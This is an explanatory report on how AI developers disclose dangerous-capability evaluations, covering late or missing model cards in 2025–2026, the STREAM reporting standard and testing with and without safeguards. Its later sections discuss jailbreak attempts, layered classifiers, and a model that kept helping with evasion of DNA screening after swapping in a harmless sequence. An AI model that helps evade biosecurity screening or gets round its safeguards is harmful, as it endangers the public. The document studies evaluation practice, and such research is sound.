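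This depends on several conditions, and dangerous-capability testing meets few of them. If this did work for AI, there would be little need for the law to require disclosure.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop when outsiders don't know whether a silent company has a result. If the example also included five developers that never ran the test, with the same spread of risk, the tested developers at 10, 20 and 30 would still publish. The seven silent developers would be the five untested ones, whose average risk is 30, and the tested ones at 40 and 50, giving an overall average of 34.3. The developers at 40 and 50 would stay silent because outsiders couldn't tell them from the untested ones, so they would look safer than if they published. A developer can also deliberately skip the test, which is the danger that METR sees in a duty to disclose.

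Outsiders also have to be able to check what a company publishes. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers can stay silent but can't get away with lying. A developer can score 10 on a weak test without lying, and the example no longer holds if outsiders can't tell that score from a 10 on a strong test. Laws against misleading statements deter false reports better than they deter weak tests.

Last, people have to react to disclosure strongly enough to outweigh its drawbacks, such as staff time, legal exposure and help to rivals. If those drawbacks matter as much to developers as six points on the scale, the developer at 40 will not publish to improve its apparent score by five, and both it and the developer at 50 will stay silent. If customers ignore catastrophic risk, even the safest developer gains nothing by publishing. Outsiders can then infer from silence only that publishing was not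 worthwhile.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Several well-known releases came without a report, or before it.

| Model | Released | Model report of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025, with a longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | None |
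| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview and advertised it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that a report was on its way. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published it a week later. Outsiders had the company's word that it had run tests, but did not know whether these covered biological weapons or cyberattacks, or what the results were. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* pointed out that Google was also warning that Gemini could reach a critical level in cybersecurity within months.

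On 16 April, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, had already complained about the delay, and now at least one governance expert called the safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

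According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. The White House pledge also did not explicitly require a report on the day of release, so Google had an argument for publishing later. But a malicious user can do the same things with a preview as with a finished product, and under this rule Google decides when the public gets the evidence by choosing when to stop calling a model experimental.

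In August 2025, five months after Google released Gemini 2.5, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish evaluations on a fixed timetable and name its outside testers. The letter had no legal force. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google stood by its processes but gave outsiders one useful fact by confirming that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had earlier refused to confirm.

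OpenAI gave a different explanation for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch story excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. It rated both of those models below High that same month, so a reader could infer that a weaker model was probably below High as well. That inference holds only if GPT-4.1 was also weaker at the dangerous tasks, which nobody outside OpenAI could check without results for those tasks.

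xAI gave no explanation for Grok 4. It presented the model in an hour-long livestream on 9 July, where, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Elon Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level". A week later the company had not answered Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had done no testing and wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes the reaction of Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic. Marks called the silence "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had done them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

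xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published six weeks after launch, gave outsiders some of the evaluation results. The company called biology its "area of highest concern". On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, the model got 60% right through the programming interface and 71% in the consumer version, while human experts got 22.1%. On BioLP-Bench, which tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the two versions scored 47% and 44% respectively, against the experts' 38.4%. xAI judged the model less able than a human professional to carry out a complete cyberattack, and had also installed filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons.

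Anyone who took the silence as bad news would have been right about the biology, but only by guessing, because in July it was just as reasonable to suspect that xAI had skipped the tests or was slow with its paperwork. The card was also incomplete. xAI's framework allowed deployment if a model answered fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries", and the online critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that the company did not state whether Grok 4 had met this limit. The card reports that the model answered at most 1% of harmful questions, even with jailbreaks, but 14% of the harmful requests in AgentHarm, a test with multi-step tasks. Whether Grok 4 met the limit depends on which of these results xAI counted.

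The consequences in all three cases were mostly embarrassment. Grossman and Milgrom's mechanism depends on customers who will switch, but most of the complaints came from policy experts, politicians and a competitor's staff, who buy few of these products. Some came from people who build on these models. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, listed the missing card among his reasons for doubting that xAI had earned developers' trust.

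### What changed in 2026

Reports have become more regular since then, but outsiders still have to work out which model a report covers. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the much more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for some dangerous biological and cyber work. They had noticed the problem by accident while testing another model. They spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saw that Pro did noticeably better, and found no system card to compare their result with.

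Mahajan and his co-author amended the post after commenters corrected them on an important point. Pro versions appear to be the same model with more computation, used to produce several lines of reasoning at once and pick the best. On this view, if the underlying model is safe enough even when attackers build their own tools around it, the Pro version is too. The pair replied that the ability of the whole system matters, however it works inside. OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 gives them some support. The company tested the Pro version separately in biology because extra computation could raise its scores and the ordinary version was already close to the High threshold.

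A month later, OpenAI (2026) explained its rule in the card for GPT-5.5. It wrote that it generally treats the model's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards. Before this explanation, the absence of a separate Pro result had many possible explanations. Readers can now infer that OpenAI's staff judged the difference unimportant, and can dispute that judgement.

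An omission is also easier to interpret when a company used to publish the missing item. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, notes that Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Anthropic evidently knew how to collect those details, so readers have more reason to ask why they disappeared than if no card had ever included them.

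It is still normal for developers of commercial AI agents not to disclose safety evaluations. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index whose researchers identified 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy. Developers disclosed safety evaluations for only four of them. Because silence is so common, an outsider has little reason to single out any one of the other nine.

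xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, has shortened its delays. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), and the newsletter *Model Drop* noticed that there was no model card. The card is dated 14 July. That is also the day on which, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company placed the model on the European market. European deadlines may have done more than criticism to get the card written, though one matching date is thin evidence. For the next model, Grok 4.6, the launch announcement and the card have the same date, 12 August.

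A model card that is published promptly may not be final. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold" without giving the threshold. The model had scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three times the expert average reported in xAI's Grok 4 card. It also scored 90.9% on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and the card stated that this test had run with safeguards on. SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July, keeping the scores but stating that the biology and chemistry tests had run "without any safeguards in place" unless otherwise stated.

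The two descriptions support different conclusions about the 90.9% score. If safeguards were on, the score would be a minimum for what the model knows, and it would also mean that the public product answers most questions of this kind. If safeguards were off, the score would not show what the product will answer.

The comparison with competitors changed even more. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. On 14 July the card gave Grok 4.5 a score of 80.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0%, with a footnote explaining that the Anthropic model had refused every task. In the revision, SpaceXAI took competitors' results from their developers' own cards, using results measured without safeguards where possible, and Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%. Two models that the first chart had left out, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, now ranked above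 Grok 4.5. The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake, because its scores for a web-search test are identical to those for an unrelated database test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also needed corrections within five days, including to the results of a hacking test, but it has a change log that shows readers which results the company corrected.

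## What must a report say before outsiders can judge the testing?

Readers could not interpret Grok 4.5's score of 90.9% on hazardous biology questions without knowing whether its safeguards had been on. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), a 28-item list of the details like this that readers need. Version 1 covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological (ChemBio) ability.

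The standard began as a checklist that one of its eight authors, Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, had written for analysing developers' weapons-related tests. Another author, Seth Donoughe, had helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test. The three lead authors each expanded Righetti's checklist independently and then merged their drafts. The group then took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tested a near-final version on two recent model reports, and the authors reworded items in response.

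Consulting staff at the companies made the standard more practical but also gave the companies some say in what others would expect of them. McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed items that reviewers thought might expose sensitive information.

### The six groups of items

| Group | Items | What the developer has to state | Misreading this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the ability and how; which scores would show that the model has or lacks it; a sample question and answer | Treating a general biology score as a measure of weapons risk |
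| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions; where the answer key came from; who or what graded the answers | Mistaking an effect of the format or the grader for a difference in ability |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and number of attempts | Mistaking a refusal or a weak attempt for inability |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions | Mistaking luck for a real difference, or a typical run for the model's best |
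| Baselines | 5 | How well people did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it | Calling a score high or low with nothing to compare it to |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; expected progress; time for review; disagreements | Assuming that the verdict follows automatically from the scores |

No single test needs all 28 items. Three of the grading items apply only when people grade the answers, and three only when another AI model does. None of these six applies to a multiple-choice test. Three of the baseline items apply only if the test had a human baseline, and two only if it did not. An open-ended test with one kind of grader and a human baseline needs the most items, 28 − 3 − 2 = 23. A multiple-choice test without a human baseline needs the fewest, 28 − 6 − 3 = 19.

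Even the format of the questions can change what a reader concludes. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI's o3 card reported the same Virology Capabilities Test score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier version may have hidden real progress because both models had reached its ceiling. OpenAI could not have flagged the difference at the time because SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

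Under the elicitation items, a developer that follows STREAM has to label whether each score came from a model with or without its safeguards. A model sometimes scores higher with its safeguards in place, as happened in two of the ChemBio tests in OpenAI's card for o1. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the extra training used to stop a model refusing can also make it less capable, and they recommend testing both versions.

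Baselines can mislead in either direction. If the experts in the comparison group had too little time or no reason to try hard, their low score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If a developer compares a new model only with earlier ones, each release may look like a small step while the absolute level of ability becomes alarming. The people and the model must also take the same test. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to a chart from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report, they had to warn readers that the virologists had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

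### Partial and full credit

Each item has a minimum and a list of further details. A report earns half a point for including everything in the minimum, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the further details. Without the minimum it earns nothing, whatever else it includes. For the item on uncertainty, the minimum is a margin of error with its confidence level. For a full point, the report must also give the number of runs, and its numbers must appear in the text, a table or chart labels.

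The information has to be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores published in a benchmark's original paper unless the model report repeats them. This makes reports longer but puts all the evidence in one place. Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every item. Reed and colleagues assessed three reports from spring 2025, and none came close to that standard, though they were among the most detailed of their time.

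### Why the number of questions matters

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 card includes results from a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Suppose a model gets 60% on a test of this length. If the questions are a random sample of all the similar questions that the testers could have asked, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 33) = 0.167

or about 17 percentage points. The model's success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. With 300 questions the margin is about 5.5 points, which narrows the range to between 54.5% and 65.5%. A test needs about four times as many questions to halve the margin.

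The same problem affects comparisons between models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for a 95% range of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly could easily have scored higher by chance.

Readers also need to know which kind of uncertainty a margin of error describes. In one of STREAM's sample answers, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% range of 42.1% to 52.5%. The range is about as wide as the variation between runs would produce, so it seems to describe how much the score would change if the developer asked the same questions again. It is little evidence of how the model would do on different questions. A short test can give almost identical scores every time and still be a poor guide to the wider skill. STREAM leaves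 the choice of measure to the developer. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may conflate different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

### From a score to a conclusion

Readers cannot tell how dangerous a model is from a score alone, even a precise and fully documented one. Six of STREAM's items concern how a report gets from scores to a judgment of danger, one about individual tests and five about the overall verdict.

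For each test, the developer has to say whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would count as strong evidence, explain why, and state whether it chose them before or after testing. McCaslin and colleagues offer a "gold standard" sample answer in which an imaginary developer has told an outside party in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Undergraduates in science and technical subjects score 60% on this test, which is multiple-choice and much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A model that scores lower than the students therefore very probably lacks the harder skill.

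A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would have to test further. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would probably not use.

This rule-out result is less reliable when the test has fewer questions. A model that would answer 65% of such questions correctly in the long run should go on to further testing. On a 33-question test, however, it would score below the 60% threshold about 24% of the time, and the developer would wrongly rule out the skill. On a 300-question test, this would happen about 3% of the time. Readers therefore need the threshold, the score and the number of questions to judge the result.

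For the overall verdict, the developer has to state what evidence would have led it to rate the model as more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues call this a falsification condition. In their example, the imaginary developer would have moved the model up a risk tier if at least three of these five things had been true:

- it beat the average human expert on two or more ChemBio benchmarks;
- it raised novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points in an uplift study;
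- red-teamers got past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts;
- internal testers found a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios;
- more than half of an expert panel thought that a safe release required stronger safeguards.

Without a rule like this, a developer whose model beats experts on every benchmark can always reply that benchmarks are only part of the evidence. The reply may be correct, but readers cannot tell what evidence would have been enough.

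The developer must also state whether it pre-registered the rule, that is, recorded it publicly or with a credible third party before seeing the results. Pre-registration makes it harder to change the rule to suit the results, and researchers in other sciences adopted it widely after many published findings failed to replicate. A developer may still change its interpretation, but it should acknowledge the change. A developer that did not pre-register the rule can still earn full credit for this item by honestly saying so.

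Reed and colleagues accept that the rule need not be binding. They want developers to register an "indicative" set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. The science is young, and a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but readers could still compare the rule with the results and ask why a company had departed from it. A company could still set conditions that no model is likely to meet, but outside experts could point this out before the results came in.

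Users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so the next item the developer has to report is a forecast of how much its performance might improve over the following three to six months and what that would mean for the risk. If anyone will be able to download and modify the model, the forecast has to cover the next 12 to 24 months as well. A reader can then tell whether a model that falls just short of a threshold is likely to stay below it.

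Developers also have to say how much time their safety staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that in some past releases staff had only hours or days. In their example, the team discusses the results for two weeks and finishes ten days before launch. Readers can infer from the timing that a team had little chance to act on its last results if it received them the night before launch, but they can't tell whether the discussion was any good.

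Finally, the developer has to report notable disagreements. In the example, three of the eight core members of a safety team object to the "medium" risk rating. One is more worried by what the testers observed in the uplift study than by its numbers, another thinks the red-teaming was too short, and the third considers the forecast too optimistic. A panel of outside experts supports the rating two to one. The company keeps the rating but agrees to retest the model sooner and monitor its use more closely. Readers learn that the decision was close, which they could not tell from the rating alone.

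This may be the hardest item for a company to satisfy. California's attorney general has already used OpenAI's published findings about its monitoring against the company in court. A report that a company approved a rating over the objections of three safety researchers would be at least as useful to a prosecutor.

### What other proposals add

Under STREAM, a report must include the affiliations of the people who designed and graded a test, but need not identify who chose and paid the people who ran it. Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, fill this gap. They cover six features of an evaluation: who carried it out, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how independent they were, and who reviewed the work. The evaluator should also give the justifications, assumptions and limitations for each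 feature.

Access matters because an outside tester who had three days with a fully safeguarded model could miss a great deal. Only seven of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored specified what resources the testers had. An Audit Card should also state what would make the results out of date, such as further fine-tuning, but none of the 20 reports did. Audit Cards apply to every kind of assessment, including uplift studies and red-teaming, but they are less specific about method and refer evaluators to the specialist literature for the details of each type of test. Some evaluators have adopted their own rules on independence. In every assessment, SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

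A reader who wants to compare a score with other published scores needs something more like a database. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring rule behind it. For example, a 99.4% on "MATH" is traced to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The tool also shows whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others.

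Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but the finding is a reason to be careful with any score that only the developer has reported. EvalEval's *All guides*, the tool's instructions, advises developers not to expect self-reported numbers alone to carry weight with careful readers. The tool's flags concern individual scores and benchmarks, so they cannot show whether a developer's verdict on a model's risk is justified. The tool's pre-registration field was empty for every benchmark, perhaps partly because its source databases do not collect that information.

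Government institutes have concentrated on how to run tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft set of voluntary practices until the end of March 2026. That July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators who adjust prompts or grading between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could use this log to see whether the testers had stopped as soon as they got a convenient score. STREAM has no item on the history of a test that is as detailed as this. However, the guidance explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, so it has no counterpart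 to STREAM's last group of items.

ISED adds that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, and that the amount of detail should depend on the audience and on how much harm the system could do.

### Objections and uptake

Developers may object to the amount of work. Up to 18 items apply to each test and five to the whole report, so a report on ten tests could need as many as 185 answers. McCaslin and colleagues reply that anyone who has run a rigorous evaluation already has most of the information, and that many answers take only a few sentences. Their three-page template lets developers state shared facts, such as the model version and the usual prompts, only once. Developers can often take much of the rest, including question counts and human scores, from a benchmark's original paper.

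This is a good answer for large companies with established tests, but it is less convincing for small outside evaluators. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting may take time away from the evaluation itself. Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical of checklists in general, which they say impose a heavy burden and have not been widely used. Their own tool collects most of its information automatically, but it can only collect what someone has published, and databases rarely include the reasoning behind a risk verdict.

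Developers might also fill in a checklist without telling readers anything useful. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting can encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether anyone independently checked the answer key, rather than how the developer made its test. An empty answer to a specific question is easier to spot, but it may still earn full credit. A developer that never compared its automated grader with human experts satisfies the relevant item if it says so and briefly explains why.

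McCaslin and colleagues' standard grades only the reporting, and they warn readers not to use it directly to judge whether a model is safe. A company could still advertise a high score as a safety rating.

A rubric that gives points for the presence of information also tends to reward long reports, but STREAM gives no credit for length as such, and a two-sentence answer can earn a full point. Adding up the points would still be misleading, because reporting the number of questions earns as much as reporting the falsification condition. A report could earn 18 of 23 points without explaining how the developer reached its verdict. Requiring reports to satisfy every item guards against this, but only if readers look at the individual grades instead of the total.

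Graders can disagree, too. Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, found that applying it "unavoidably required some subjective judgement". Usually two of the three scored each test separately, and all three then settled disagreements in meetings, occasionally by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. People who did not write the standard might find it harder to agree.

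McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise STREAM as the science matured. As far as is known, no second version had appeared by early December 2026, and no developer had publicly committed to following STREAM, though some may use it internally. STREAM has no edition for cybersecurity, the category in which OpenAI now rates its leading models Critical.

Version 1 also excludes human uplift studies, though an appendix gives some provisional advice based on interviews with people who have run them. In these studies, for example, participants who are supposed to work without AI may use a chatbot at home, and one person's contaminated equipment can ruin another's samples in a shared laboratory. The appendix recommends that evaluators report what they did to prevent such problems, what training participants had in using AI, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

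## What do model reports disclose, and what do they leave out?

Model reports usually include scores and a verdict, but often leave out details that outsiders need to check how the developer reached the verdict from the scores. The most detailed evidence comes from Reed and colleagues, who in October 2025 used the STREAM checklist to assess three reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were published before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what the companies chose to include without it.

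### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues' sample was skewed towards more open companies, because it included only those that had promised to test for ChemBio risk and had published a report on a frontier model with enough detail to grade. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or had written too little about their ChemBio tests for a useful comparison.

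Because time was short, only one author scored the Gemini report before all three discussed it. Two had separately scored the tests in the other reports.

Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria, apparently because some of STREAM's 28 items are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by at least one report on some test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven even partly, and no company came close to meeting 16 on a single test.

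| Report | Most criteria at least partly met for one test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 (55%) | ProtocolQA, with open-ended questions |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 (48%) | Questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 (26%) | The Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP |

Quality varied even within a single report. OpenAI met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test.

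The gap between 16 and 11 suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, all three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google reported labelled margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company left out something that at least one competitor published about the same test, so secrecy is unlikely to explain these omissions.

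### What a missing detail can hide

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and its chart of six ChemBio tests showed the new model somewhat ahead of them on each test. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

Google's model did not score clearly below the experts on any of the six tests, so the scores gave no grounds for ruling out a capability. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test, but a reader who saw only Google's chart would not have known that the scores needed explaining.

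o3 and o1 tied on the easier, single-answer format of the virology test. OpenAI stated that it used this format but did not warn that it might hide a difference between strong models. OpenAI did much better with ProtocolQA, where it clearly explained its change of format.

Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic described it as covering knowledge of these weapons and specific steps in making them, but gave no sample question. As Reed and colleagues point out, a reader can't tell whether the model had to retrieve facts or to reason and plan, or how detailed its answers had to be. Recalling the name of a historical weapons programme and finding the flaw in a production plan could both count as bioweapons knowledge, but only the second would worry most biologists. Because the test is private, readers can't look up the questions as they could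 with a public benchmark, and have only Anthropic's description to go on.

### Three things that no report included

All three companies missed the same seven criteria. Among these, Reed and colleagues highlight sample questions, full details of elicitation, and falsification conditions (what evidence would have changed the verdict).

Developers may leave out sample questions because a question about a weapon can be sensitive, or because a published question may end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen. OpenAI had already done this in a 2024 study of biological threats. Publishing one question out of 33 would also do little to contaminate a test.

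The three companies gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for a reader to judge whether a score was close to the model's best. Full disclosure is harder to justify here, because a complete account of the prompts and tools that bring out a model's knowledge of pathogens could help an attacker and might also be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing as much as possible and having an independent party vouch for the rest.

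Neither of these reasons explains the missing falsification conditions very well. A sentence such as "we would have rated the model higher if it had beaten experts on four of these tests" would not help an attacker. Companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, but OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" for internal use. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each benchmark, but it did not explain how the results combined, so a reader would not know whether passing two thresholds out of six was enough to change the rating.

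A company may also dislike falsification conditions because they limit its freedom to release a model. Reed and colleagues do not suggest this, and the omission is not evidence of motive. Still, of the three omissions, this one harms the public most and is the easiest to fix.

### Scores with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers must test each model with and without its safeguards, because a score without them shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and a score with them shows whether they work.

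A model tested with its safeguards on may score low because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because it refuses to share it. A successful jailbreak gains an attacker little in the first case, but in the second, only the refusals keep the attacker from getting the knowledge. If the model scored low because it lacked the knowledge, the developer also has no evidence that its safeguards could restrain its next model if that model is more capable.

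Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published on an older generation of models and found that most reported results only with safeguards or only without them. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not define the term or report how the finished products behaved. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Meta wrote that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what attackers could do with Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

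Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download these models. Users can then remove the filters and train away the refusals, so the models' scores without safeguards matter more than their scores with them.

Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment on four models to show how the two results combine. They measured chemistry knowledge with questions from WMDP, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. The last column below is the product of the two results, a very rough estimate of the share of dangerous requests that would get a correct answer.

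| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests the model complied with | Rough share of dangerous requests with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | 35–38% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Below 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Below 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Below 7% |

The multiplication assumes that a model is equally likely to be right whether or not it would refuse, and the scores include lucky guesses. Even with these limits, the results show that either measure alone can mislead. Knowledge scores make GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, while compliance rates make o1 look as safe as Gemini, even though o1 knows far more and would be more dangerous if its refusals failed.

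Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the four models without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a substitute. They chose their cut-offs for concern, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, arbitrarily. They describe the exercise as a demonstration of the method, not a safety assessment of the models.

Two scores, one with all protections and one with none, may not be enough when a product has several layers of protection. SecureBio gave its DNA-screening task to three versions of GPT-6.2 Astra: one unprotected, one fully protected, and one that had refusal training but lacked classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous biology. The version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models in the same configuration had refused them all.

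The safeguards worked perfectly, but on this task nearly all the protection came from the classifiers. The two extreme results alone would not have shown this. It matters because an attacker might bypass the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one but kept helping with the evasion, which reduces the immediate risk but still teaches a method. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

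A model's score also depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. The score of about 61% that SecureBio reported on the Virology Capabilities Test excludes questions the model refused. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. It scores 60% if refusals are excluded and 36% if they count as wrong. The first number is a better measure of knowledge, and the second is closer to what a user would get. SecureBio explains which method it used, but a reader couldn't tell from a bare percentage in a table.

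Reports of safeguard tests also need to state how many attempts the attacker had. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports some jailbreak results by the number of attempts the attacker gets, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The card also explains that these tests leave out production safeguards such as classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the product's protection.

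A result measured with safeguards on can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers on the same 542 biology prompts, because a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models hardly changed over a month in autumn 2026, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, which made it more useful to biologists. A company could loosen its refusals of dangerous prompts in the same way, and the launch report would still show the old figure.

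### What the 2026 cards add

Reed and colleagues assessed reports that are now about a year and a half old, and already had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. OpenAI's later cards support that impression in at least one area. The GPT-5.6 card shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does, where OpenAI might once have given only a single score. A score that is still rising at the highest setting is best read as a minimum, because more computation might raise it further. More thinking alone probably won't help once scores level off, though better prompts or tools still might.

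The biology chapter of the GPT-6.2 card includes several new tests. Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the ones he had not seen before, and those descriptions are relevant to all three gaps from 2025.

The task descriptions explain what the model has to do but, without sample questions, don't show how hard it is. In Bio-Probe, the test based on unpublished experiments, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The hypotheses could range from ones obvious to a student to ones that divide specialists, so even one example would help readers judge the difficulty. OpenAI has good reason to keep the current questions private, because the academics who ran the experiments have not published their results. It could release a question once the results behind it are published.

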